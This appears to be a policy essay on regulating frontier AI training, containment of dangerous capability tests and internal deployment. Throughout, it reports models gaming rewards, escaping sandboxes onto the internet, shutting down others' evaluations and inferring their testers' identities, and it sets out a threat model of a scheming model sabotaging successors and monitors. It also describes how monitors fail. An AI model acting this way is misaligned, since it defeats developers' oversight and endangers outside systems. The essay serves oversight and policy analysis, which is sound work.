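With an emergency power to halt a training run, officials could wait for a sign of danger instead of forecasting it, but they would need to hear about the sign and recognise it. In late May 2026, OpenAI's staff saw a model under test reaching the internet, and the company was still running the same tests in July. An emergency order would also need to cover what happens to the latest checkpoint.

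### Smaller stops that companies have made

Companies have shown that they can stop part of a training process without ending it. In February 2026, during the reinforcement learning of Mythos Preview, engineers at Anthropic noticed the model leaving notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. It also added excessive disclaimers to its answers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before these habits appeared, discarded three days of training, and changed the environments before continuing.

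A developer that keeps its checkpoints can restore a model to an earlier version. The older fields have no close equivalent, since nobody can undo a virus's escape. Restoring a checkpoint works only if the developer notices the problem soon enough and the model hasn't done anything outside the company in the meantime. The habits Anthropic saw happened to be visible in the model's output, but a new skill that no test had covered might not be.

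By spring, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. In some runs it had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which it tries to avoid because this could teach a model to hide its thinking. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the system that runs them. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could get by cheating, and reinstated them only after repairs. Human reviewers still sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

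The incidents of July 2026 led to a third stop. Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks while it built a monitor for them, and some were still waiting for review at the end of August. OpenAI committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning after its models broke into Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, which also noted that neither company was stopping altogether.

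The bill's sponsors complained in a press release that AI companies had taken no "meaningful steps" to live up to earlier statements about safety (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders). That seems too harsh a description of these pauses, which delayed the companies and corrected real faults. But each company decided for itself when to stop and restart, and nobody outside could check the decision as it was made.

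The companies were also mostly dealing with bad behaviour and weak containment. The February rollback removed some of Mythos Preview's bad behaviour without making it worse at hacking. To limit a capability, a company would have to stop a training run that was going well, which is much harder to ask. In its August account of the pauses, Anthropic distinguished between a company's own decisions to put safety before speed and a joint arrangement across the industry. It wanted the joint arrangement to be "lawful, verifiable, effective" and to begin as soon as possible.

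### Lost benefits, foreign rivals and safety research

The most obvious drawback of a ban on training is losing everything useful the next model would have done. When Casar presented the bill, he said he was excited about "medical breakthroughs" and answered this worry by saying that the pause wouldn't cover all AI. If a restriction applied only to new training, people could keep using existing models. His answer is weaker for his own bill, because its list of precursor traits may well cover models that hospitals and laboratories already use.

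Nobody can say which discoveries a model that was never trained would have made, or what harm it would have done, so opponents of a pause can imagine very large benefits and supporters can imagine very large disasters. A temporary pause mainly delays the benefits, which is easier to justify than giving them up. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, makes this distinction in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026). He thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps even for years, and wants a federal AI agency, but he opposes a permanent ban that the United States would impose on its own.

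Many opponents of restricting training worry most about other countries. If one country stops training and another continues, the dangerous model still gets made. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and that the United States was well ahead of China and would stay there. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, reject a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement. He answered that no other industry gets to set its own rules based on its own tolerance for risk.

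That is a fair point about American companies, but it doesn't cover foreign ones. The bill would partly address this by making the new department work with the State Department towards international agreements. The sponsors' summary adds export controls, which could slow other countries by limiting the chips they can buy. The argument about a race also depends on who is ahead. A country with a large lead can pause for some months more easily than one whose rival is close behind, so Trump's claim about the lead slightly weakens his case against stopping.

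An agreement to restrict training would need verification. Representative Ro Khanna has called for a deal with China on basic inspections and safety standards. Training is easier to inspect than most of what governments might want to check, since inspectors could find a site with 50,000 chips fairly easily. Working out what the chips are doing is harder, because a data centre can serve customers one week and train a new model the next, and its electricity use won't necessarily show the difference. Inspectors would need records from inside the building, which governments may be reluctant to share with a rival.

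Safety researchers have a different reason to worry about a ban: some of their experiments consist of training a badly behaved model. In one that Anthropic described in August 2026, researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulated tests, the resulting model tried to break out of its sandbox, attack other companies' systems and tamper with its own rewards. It was also willing to give advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training didn't behave nearly as badly, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. The experiment is good evidence that faulty environments can make a model dangerous.

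A rule could allow this kind of work by exempting small amounts of further training on existing models, as the draft treaty's 10^23 limit in effect does. Supporters of a pause can also point out that researchers don't yet understand existing models and could usefully spend years studying them. Both replies are reasonable, but judging by AISI's simulated exercises, results from today's models might not hold for the first one trained after a pause. That model could also be much more capable if companies had spent the pause collecting chips and improving their algorithms.

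## Restricting how dangerous capabilities are tested

Banning tests of a trained model's dangerous capabilities would leave those capabilities in place and keep both the developer and the government from learning what the model can do. But allowing the tests means letting someone run the dangerous system, often with its safeguards off. Lawmakers could instead ban only the riskiest tests, require containment, limit who may test, or make testers use less dangerous substitutes.

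### Banning some tests

A ban on all such tests would make sense only if training stopped too. Otherwise companies would keep producing models without knowing which safeguards they needed. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI's pre-release tests with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities, which attackers might otherwise have found first. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI stopped both training and testing its strongest models for a time while it improved their safety and security. OpenAI says the pause hurt it competitively.

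A narrower ban could cover tests that involve other people's systems. EquiStamp, a testing company, received a request for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, in which models would exploit serious unpublished flaws. Chris Canal, who runs the company, told Axios that to do this responsibly he would have to buy the flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. One frontier company told him that its model could instead look for new flaws on the open internet.

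Banning tests on live systems without the owner's permission would hinder researchers fairly little. They can install copies of most software in a sandbox and let the model search for vulnerabilities there. They would learn less about how a model copes with a real organisation, whose staff make mistakes and sometimes notice intruders. But a company can volunteer its own network for such tests, as many already do for human security testers.

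### Testing under set containment

In August 2026, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to a set of practices that Anthropic also follows.

By default, the sandbox should have no internet access. Its only outside connection should be to the model, which runs elsewhere, and the access keys for that connection should stay outside the sandbox. If the model can't reach a company's systems, it can't attack them, whatever it believes about its surroundings. Keeping the keys outside presumably also prevents an agent from using them to start more copies of the model. If a test needs internet access, Anthropic and the tester first have to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that exceeds the test's limits.

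Testers should verify that the sandbox is isolated before every evaluation. Anthropic had been relying largely on the sandbox's configuration, with no other safeguard if the configuration was wrong. It now also wants testers to have the model look for flaws in its own sandbox, first by studying the configuration and then by trying to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People should supervise this check closely, and it should run without an internet connection and ideally inside a second sandbox. A brief check could easily miss a rare kind of escape that might still occur in a full evaluation, which can involve thousands of runs. The check is itself a test of a dangerous capability, and it works only if the model tries hard and reports honestly.

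Testers should also confirm that each task has a solution. When a target is offline or a task is impossible, agents often look for another way to finish, which makes them more likely to leave the permitted area.

The prompt should list the permitted targets, actions and networks, and phrase the limits as instructions. The instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone has left a connection open by mistake, whereas the statement "You do not have internet access" would then be false and could lead the model to treat a real company as part of the exercise.

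Finally, a monitor should follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run. If the model goes out of scope, the monitor should end the run and alert a person, since reviewing a transcript the next day can't stop an attack. The monitor also needs to be given the scope of the exercise, because the model is supposed to carry out attacks within it.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains why this kind of monitoring is difficult. Existing tools flag most of a model's legitimate attacks as suspicious. The real problems occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the company's advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. If one run in 10,000 is bad, a monitor that catches it but wrongly stops 1% of good runs would also stop about 100 good runs. Staff who deal with that many false alarms may start to dismiss them.

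### Changes at other testers and shared guidance

AISI still permits internet access, but its staff must now justify it instead of treating it as the default. AISI had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier generations of models and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. It now also checks that the intended solution to each task works. It made these changes with help from the National Cyber Security Centre before resuming most testing.

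Irregular plans to document each test's set-up and assumptions with its customers to prevent another misunderstanding about who has disabled what. It also recommends rechecking fictional company names before every run, because people constantly register new web addresses. It has set up a team to challenge its assumptions about containment and has promised a white paper on best practice.

In August, OpenAI announced a review of its approach to third-party testing. The review was to cover how the company identifies higher-risk evaluations, agrees on their scope, and decides on requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. It would also set expectations for isolation, credentials, monitoring, stopping a test and reporting incidents. OpenAI promised to bring together other developers, independent evaluators and national AI institutes within weeks.

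The nearest thing to a shared standard is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published in October 2026 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It sets out ten practices for training and evaluating "super intelligence", the US government's current term for advanced AI. Much of the advice on prevention resembles Anthropic's, but the agencies give more attention to what happens after something goes wrong: keeping evidence, shutting the activity down, strengthening containment before restarting, and telling the people affected, the government and the public.

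The agencies also warn developers not to rely only on other AI systems to monitor a model under test, which would change how the industry works. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that frontier companies depend almost entirely on AI monitors because there is too much data for people to read. The agencies want both people and AI systems to attack the controls before anyone relies on them, and senior executives to take part in decisions to pause or restart.

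The Australian government followed in November with *Securing AI testing environments*. It advises testers to use credentials that expire quickly, to rehearse emergency shutdowns, and not to rely only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

All of this guidance is voluntary. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI hopes to develop practices that could later become formal standards, but it doesn't ask for requirements. *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that US senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds have urged the administration to mandate safety standards and independent testing. Voluntary rules have probably been enough to change behaviour at organisations that had just had embarrassing incidents over the summer, but they do much less to change a developer that has had no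 incident or hasn't noticed one.

### Licensed and government testers

A government could allow only licensed organisations to run tests with safeguards off. Unfiltered models would then run in fewer places, and a licence could require inspections, live monitoring and incident reports. But AISI and Irregular would have been obvious candidates for a licence, and both had incidents. Licensing is therefore useful mainly for enforcing containment rules.

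Reserving the most sensitive tests for government has a stronger rationale, because officials can compare a model's answers with secret information about weapons or hacking methods that a private tester may not be allowed to see. But the public might learn very little. The Trump administration finalised voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities in August 2026 (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The standards for those tests are classified, so outside researchers can't find mistakes in them (Campus Technology, 2026, *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*). Two months earlier, the administration had reportedly told a body linked to the Commerce Department to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national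 security push*).

Government testers also need access to models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on goodwill. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has defended the voluntary system but hasn't ruled out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. Private testers similarly depend on the companies. "You have to stay on their good side," Lawrence Chan told Axios, and he blamed this dependence for much of the difficulty of testing.

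Developers couldn't easily hand all their testing to a government. They test checkpoints throughout training, and waiting for the government to test each one would either stall training or encourage them to test less often.

People also disagree about which outsiders deserve trust. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. The signatories want these evaluators to keep full editorial control and refuse any payment that depends on their findings. They say no frontier company should own or govern an evaluation organisation, or have other significant business with it. They also want each company to admit several organisations and let them publish their disagreements.

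*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators face criticism for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk. Other critics ask why Anthropic and OpenAI rely on small nonprofits such as METR and Redwood Research when established security firms could do some of the work. Security firms may well be better at finding holes in a sandbox, but they wouldn't necessarily know how to tell whether a model is hiding what it can do.

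Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body that would test advanced models before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces the idea to a July essay by Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who modelled the body on the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. Such a body could probably start work sooner than a new government agency, but companies would help choose their own examiners.

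### Component skills and weaker models

Testers can avoid eliciting a full dangerous behaviour by measuring its parts. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks autonomy through basic precursor skills and simplified versions of AI research and self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers. For self-replication, a tester might check whether the model can rent a server with play money and, in a separate test, whether it can move a large file past a simple access control. Neither test would involve a working copy of the model running outside the developer's control.

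This method is good at showing that a model lacks something it would need, but much less informative about a model that has all the parts. If a model has an independent 95% chance of completing each step of a 32-step attack, like the one in AISI's simulated company network, it would complete the whole attack about 19% of the time (0.95^32). If it can also notice failures and retry each failed step once, its chance per step rises to 99.75% and its chance of completing the attack to about 92%. Testing each step separately with a single attempt would give 95% in both cases.

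Testing a weaker model is safer still, and it can expose faults in the test. But in AISI's simulated exercises, behaviour changed greatly and irregularly from one model to the next, so good results from last year's model are weak evidence about this year's.

### Time, access and realism

Testers were already short of time before these extra checks. Some told Axios that they now get days with a model before release instead of weeks. They often share a single connection with a usage cap, and reach the cap before they finish. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. Unless developers start earlier or release later, testers will have to verify the sandbox, check names and let the model attack its own container in the same period.

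A rushed test can make a model look safer than it is. AISI found that letting an agent use more computing power changes its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. An attacker with a month to work can use more than the tester allowed.

Isolation can have the same effect. One of Irregular's tests checks whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company get into a production database. Testers can put in the sandbox, in advance, the manuals and tools a real employee would find online, or let the model visit a short list of approved sites, but the model gets only what they thought to provide. Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical for this reason.

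The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, recommends in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* that security concerns should not get in the way of safety-critical work. This is a real risk with containment, because a developer could cite it to keep out testers who are critical of the developer, and would sometimes be right. A law that required strict containment would work better if it also guaranteed testers a minimum amount of time and access.

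### Grading containment by ability

Biologists match laboratory precautions to the pathogen, and testers could do something similar for models. A scale for hacking tests might look like this:

| What is known about the model | Containment for its next test |
| --- | --- |
| Fails expert hacking tasks | Ordinary sandbox, approved websites only, review of transcripts afterwards |
| Solves expert tasks but has not escaped a practice sandbox | No internet, isolation verified each time, live monitor that can end a run |
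| Has escaped a practice sandbox | Separate hardware, a second sandbox, people watching throughout |
| New and untested | The strictest level, until results justify a lower one |

Tools for the middle rows exist, such as SandboxEscapeBench, a set of tests AISI introduced in March 2026 to measure whether agents can break out of their sandboxes. A graded scale would also save money and preserve some realism in tests of models that don't need the full precautions.

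The comparison with biology begins to fail in the last row. A laboratory usually knows roughly how dangerous a pathogen is before handling it, because people or animals have already caught it. No such record exists for a new model. Its grade depends on test results, but testers need the grade to know how to run the tests. Starting every new model at the strictest level is sensible, but that level is also the least realistic, so a model could receive a lower grade because it failed at tasks it would have managed with internet access. It might also do badly on purpose. A grade would go out of date with the next checkpoint, or whenever someone gave the same model better tools.

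Unlike a pathogen, an AI model can also look for a way out of containment. AISI ran an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite countermeasures, the agent worked out which organisation was testing it, inferred the identity of a staff member and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. It didn't escape, but a model could use that kind of information to deceive its testers. Testers also can't rely on the same sandbox for a new model the way a lab can generally rely on the same air lock for a new virus, because the new model may find a software flaw that the earlier model and the sandbox's builders missed.

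AI testers have some advantages over biologists, but only while the model is still inside the sandbox. They can stop every copy there at once and replay a run to see what happened.

### Whether containment can keep up

Many security specialists think people can test and mostly control these models with well-established security measures and policy choices (Johnson, 2026, *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*). Most of the incidents of 2026 support this view, since the models went through connections that someone had left open. Irregular likewise believes that better use of existing safeguards could have prevented most incidents of this kind.

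Irregular adds that this may stop being true as models get stronger, and Chan doubts that people can build a secure sandbox for something much smarter than they are. The OpenAI break-out is the best evidence for their view, because those models found previously unknown flaws in a service that was supposed to be safe. One case can't show that every sandbox will fail, and OpenAI had ignored warnings that a more careful tester would have acted on. But a model that makes thousands of attempts has to find only one route that the defenders left open.

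The two sides are partly talking about different models. Established controls are a good safeguard for the models that testers have now, if testers apply them. They offer much less assurance about a model that is better at finding flaws than everyone who checked the sandbox.

Testers could remove more routes by running a model on machines with no outside network connection. Anthropic doesn't go this far, since outside testers connect to the model remotely. Without that connection, testers would have to work at the developer's site or receive a copy of the weights, which would give thieves a second place to steal them from. People would still have to read the model's output, and a sufficiently capable model might persuade or trick them into taking something out of the isolated system.

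A rule could require developers to show, before running a new model in a sandbox, that the sandbox has withstood determined attempts to breach it by human experts and by the strongest model already available. This would be decent evidence that the sandbox can contain a slightly more capable model, but poor evidence if the new model is much more capable. If the expected increase in ability is too large for anyone to vouch for the sandbox, developers can't use testing to find out whether the model is safe to run, and a government would have to decide before training whether they should build it.

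## Restricting use inside the company

The company that makes a new model is usually the first to use it for real work, often weeks or months before customers can. Many people who want to restrict dangerous capabilities therefore now want restrictions to begin with this internal use.

### How much research the models do

In a September 2026 post about measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the exact figure may be off, but even half that share would be a very fast rise. Anthropic's August risk report disclosed that the company also keeps at least one model somewhat stronger than Mythos 5 for internal use only.

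When AI takes over part of research, the speedup depends mostly on the part that's left. If AI does a share *p* of the work instantly, and people do the rest at their old speed, research speeds up by a factor of 1 / (1 − *p*). That factor is only about 1.35 when AI does 26% of the work, but it is 10 at 90% and 100 at 99%. The formula is crude, since AI's share does take time and AI also helps people with the rest. Still, this is why people who worry about acceleration pay so much attention to the last few tasks that need a person.

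METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) also deals with risks from the AI agents that companies use internally.

### Apollo Research's case

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), written for the testing organisation Apollo Research, made an early and detailed case for governing internal use. It defines internal deployment as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Such a system may have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the public version, and the company can assign it to its most valuable work, AI research.

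Their main worry is a scheming model, one that covertly and strategically pursues goals its developer didn't intend. Staff might ask such a model to improve some training code, and later to take over some of the safety researchers' work. For this it would need access to chips, training data and the tests for the next model. It could then make a small change that leads its successor to share its goals, or that stops a monitor from detecting certain actions. The successor could pass the tests and get a larger role.

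A second danger is runaway acceleration, in which AI systems that do research produce better AI systems, which then do research faster. Stix and colleagues expect this to favour whichever company is already ahead. They think such a company might release less, because each release shows competitors what it can do. If it did, outsiders would know least about the most capable models.

Acceleration leads to the third danger, concentrated power. A few people could control systems far more capable than anyone else's before governments knew they existed. Stix and colleagues argue that this could disrupt democratic institutions, gradually or abruptly.

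In April 2025 these risks were mostly hypothetical, and Apollo acknowledged how little outsiders knew about internal use. Since then, the strongest evidence has been for acceleration, given how quickly Claude's share of Anthropic's research grew. Companies have also had trouble containing their internal models. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) mentions a case from September 2026 where an internal OpenAI model exploited a network misconfiguration to get limited internet access. But the models in the 2026 incidents seem to have been trying to finish the tasks they were given, which isn't scheming in Apollo's sense. There is hardly any evidence about concentrated power, and there may not be much until it is too late to be useful.

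Stix and colleagues recommend that companies test a system for scheming before staff use it, and limit who may use it and for what. An oversight board and a technical team would supervise these decisions. Companies would describe the system to selected government agencies before internal use began, and they would plan with governments for emergencies. All of these steps would be voluntary.

### Where testing becomes use

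Apollo's definition is broad enough to cover an evaluator who runs a hacking test, because the evaluator also works for the developer. That breadth suits a policy that asks for precautions in both testing and use. A rule that restricts use but not testing needs a narrower definition, and ordinary work at an AI company makes one hard to write.

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a new checkpoint is any good. She asks it to fix a bug in the company's data-loading code, which she knows well. It changes three files, the fix works, and she fills in a form rating the model. Up to this point she has run a small test. Then she adds the fix to the shared codebase, because writing it again by hand would waste time.

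In another team, a researcher asks the current model to write 500 exercises for testing its successor, along with the scripts that score them. Only the successor is being tested. The company is using the current model for real work, though everyone involved would call this testing. If the scripts accept wrong answers, the company may misjudge the new model, and if it reuses the exercises as training environments, it will also train the new model on those errors.

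A third researcher leaves the model to look for a better training method overnight. It starts small training runs on 500 chips, reads the results, rewrites the code and tries again. By morning it has a method that works. If the researcher compares the result with what a person could have done, the night's work is also an evaluation of the model's research ability.

| | Purpose | Scale | Permissions |
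| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineer tries the model on her own code | A test and a repair | One task, though thousands of colleagues may do the same | Edits code that a person then reviews |
| Model writes tests for its successor | Testing one model, using another | A few hundred files | Writes files that other people rely on |
| Model runs experiments overnight | Research, and perhaps a test of research skill | 500 chips for 12 hours | Starts jobs and changes code with nobody watching |

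Purpose is the worst guide of the three, because each case has more than one purpose and the company gets to say which is the main one. If the law exempted testing, companies would label a good deal of other work as testing.

Scale is easier to measure, and regulators in other fields use it. In the United States, a company can generally test a new pesticide on up to ten acres of land without an experimental permit. Scale also matters for AI, because rare failures add up. If 2,000 employees each gave a model 20 tasks a day, they would exceed the 141,006 test runs in Anthropic's July review within four days. But the damage from a pesticide trial grows roughly with the acreage, whereas a model with broad permissions can do a lot of damage in one session, as when Mythos Preview shut down other people's evaluations. The overnight run also uses too little compute to trigger most compute rules.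 At the speeds assumed earlier for training, 500 H100 chips perform about 9 × 10^21 operations in 12 hours, which is below even the draft treaty's lowest threshold.

Permissions are probably the best way to separate testing from use, because they limit what the model can damage and an inspector can check them without guessing what anybody intended. They also have to cover what happens to the model's output, or the model that writes tests would look harmless. A workable rule might count a session as use if the model can change a system the company relies on, or if the company keeps the output for such a system. The engineer's experiment would then become use when she added the fix to the codebase. The overnight run would count as testing only if the model worked on isolated machines and the company threw away the results, which it is unlikely to do if they are good.

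Such a rule isn't perfect. Staff can change permissions in a minute, and the incidents of 2026 showed that a model's real permissions may differ from the ones its developer thinks it has.

### What enacted rules require

Maheshwari and colleagues explain that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice all require frontier developers to plan how they will manage the risks of internal use and to carry out that plan. Developers must also write risk reports that describe their safeguards and the risks that remain.

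SB 53, in force since January 2026, addresses internal use most directly. A large developer must publish a safety framework that covers internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. The developer must also review its risk assessments before it releases a model or decides to "use it extensively internally". That threshold depends on the scale of use, but the law doesn't define it. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it proposes.

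New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois's SB 315, which resembles the other two state laws, takes effect at the same time. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the Illinois law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor could check whether a company had followed its own plan. The EU code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

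These are mostly duties to plan and report. None requires a company to get permission before its staff start using a model, or gives an official a dedicated power to order the staff to stop. The European Commission can restrict a model's sale or have the company withdraw it from the market, but that wouldn't obviously affect a model that only employees in San Francisco use. SB 53 comes closest to a stopping power, though indirectly. A company decides what to promise in its published framework but must then comply with it, so if it promises to hold back a model that fails a certain test, breaking that promise also breaks the law.

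Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, in the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), describe SB 53 as a response to the dilemma that acting early could entrench bad policy while waiting could leave society exposed. The law deliberately lets companies design their own precautions and has them disclose the evidence, which government bodies can then check. Singer and colleagues consider it a critical first step but think California still has to deal with AI that fully automates AI research.

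Reports are useful only if they cover the right events. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company could plausibly conclude that a model that broke out and copied some data met neither condition.

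### The SAFE AI Act

In late 2026, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, all members of Congress, proposed going much further. They published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and a discussion draft on December 2. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an issue of the newsletter Transformer, the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal as well as external deployment. Models would have to meet safety standards set by the government, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

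Testing before internal deployment makes sense only if the testing doesn't itself count as internal deployment, so the final text will need to distinguish them somehow. How much the tests would delay a company depends on their length. A government test as short as Anthropic's 24-hour hold on Mythos Preview would hardly slow anyone down, but a six-week test would have taken up all the time staff had with that model before its announcement. Evaluators who already work inside the company could shorten the wait by testing checkpoints during training.

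Hashim and colleagues report that the draft would also let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) make companies set and follow "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development. CAISI could also require a specified level of meaningful human oversight. They write that it could, in effect, ban fully automated AI research and development.

Suppose a bound on capabilities let a company at most double the length of the tasks its models can complete every six months. The company would learn whether it had complied only after training and testing a new model, and would then have to lock up a model that had improved too much. An inspector can check a bound on inputs, such as chips or the number of AI agents doing research, in advance. The weakness of an input bound is that the same inputs produce more capability each year.

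Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. If Congress passed the bill in mid-2027, they would begin around the end of 2028. Eighteen months is a long time, given that Claude's share of Anthropic's research went from under 1% to 26% in six months. But CAISI would have to write standards and hire people who understand these systems, and few regulators have done that faster. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but would lack most of the testing needed to know when to issue one.

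Jacobs has described that power as targeted at models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) also proposes civil penalties and would leave states free to adopt stronger rules. In the same document, Maloy talks about companies doing their homework before their systems "go into wide use", which sounds more like a rule about release, so supporters may not all want the line drawn in the same place.

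### Pausing self-improvement

In December, California lawmakers introduced a package of bills that would restrict the internal use of AI to improve AI. State Senator Jerry McNerney's bill would temporarily pause the development of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones without human intervention. Another of his bills would require continuous human oversight by outside evaluators, according to The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026).

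The pause depends on a definition, and Lorica, who is generally cautious about new regulation, isn't sure what it would prohibit. He distinguishes an AI system that makes a single limited improvement from one that improves the process for making further improvements. The distinction is clear in theory, but a single change can fit both descriptions. If a company's coding agent speeds up a training pipeline, it makes a limited improvement to one piece of software and also makes every later model cheaper to train. Lorica asks whether the pause would cover this, and whether it would if the agent ran the experiments and picked the best results, as the model in the overnight case does.

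A narrow definition would cover only research with no people in it. A company could then comply by having somebody approve the overnight results each morning. A broad definition would cover any AI contribution to AI research, and would stop programmers at these companies from using tools that programmers elsewhere use. A compromise would prohibit changes to how a company trains its models unless a person has understood and approved them. This resembles the human oversight in the SAFE AI Act, and it would need a limit on how much one person can approve, because somebody who approves 200 changes in an hour hasn't understood them.

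Senator Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act, introduced with Attorney General Rob Bonta, would limit AI self-improvement rather than ban it. The San Francisco Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill would cap the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving labs can spend on self-improvement. The state's Office of Emergency Services would adjust the caps every quarter, and the labs would file monthly reports for independent reviewers to verify. If progress threatened security or developers' control of their systems, the office could also restrict the use of AI to automate AI research or delay the internal deployment of new models, powers that SB 53 does not give the state.

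A cap on the share of chips a company may spend on self-improvement doesn't limit the total number it spends. If a company with 500,000 chips may use 20% of them this way, it can double that research by buying another 500,000. The company also has to decide what counts as self-improvement. A large training run may produce a model that both serves customers and does research, and its developer would have a strong incentive to record the run as product development. Adjusting the cap each quarter could correct for growth, but it wouldn't settle how to count such runs.

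Lorica discusses two other ways to control research by internal models. The first would have companies evaluate a model before using it to develop its successor. He finds this practical in principle, but asks who would set the criteria and doubts that a lab's own assessment would be enough. The second would reverse the usual order and require three to nine months of public use before a model could do internal research. Lorica is unconvinced, because public use may not reveal what a model would do with access to a lab's training systems. He seems right, and the proposal would also expose the public to a model before the people best placed to notice its faults had worked with it.

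### Secrets, delays and enforcement

Companies have good reasons to keep their internal use private. A detailed account would reveal to competitors what model is coming, how much computing power goes into research and which methods work. It could also help someone steal the weights.

The usual reply is to send sensitive details to the government in confidence and publish the rest. SB 53 already lets companies redact trade secrets and security information from what they publish, provided they keep the full version. Maheshwari and colleagues would likewise have companies send their data on insider threats mainly to regulators. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* divides the information more finely, into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance, and weighs the benefits and risks of disclosing each. For example, a company could publish its rules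 for who may approve internal use at little risk, but should keep private a list of the attacks its monitors miss. However, confidential reports leave the public relying on officials to read them and act, and a government office that holds the secrets of every leading lab would be an attractive target for break-ins.

Restrictions could also slow safety work. Safety researchers want the newest model early, to study it and to use it in their other research. If a law had kept Mythos Preview idle for two months, Anthropic would have learned two months later about the bad behaviour that only internal use revealed.

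An exemption for safety research would bring back the problem of making the rule depend on purpose, and Apollo's scheming model does its damage while helping with safety research. An exemption based on the model's permissions would be safer. During the waiting period, safety staff could study a model in a sandbox and have it analyse copies of old experiments, as long as it couldn't change training code or the tests for other models. They would lose some of its help, mainly on the tasks where a hidden fault would matter most.

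Enforcement is probably the weakest point of the current rules. California can fine a company at most $1 million per violation, and the strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. For the smallest of these developers, that is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Companies may worry more about lawsuits. In November 2026, Bonta sued OpenAI, accusing it of losing control of models it was developing and of failing to disclose this and related incidents promptly.

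A government has to find out what happened before it can punish anyone, and internal use takes place on private servers. Evaluators who work inside the company would help. Lorica notes that Anthropic already gives METR researchers access much like an employee's, and the SAFE AI Act would give government staff similar access. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed inspectors at nuclear power plants and rotated them so that they don't grow too close to the operators. But a reactor changes little from year to year, while an AI company may replace its main internal model several times a year. Lorica expects government agencies to struggle to hire enough people who can keep up.

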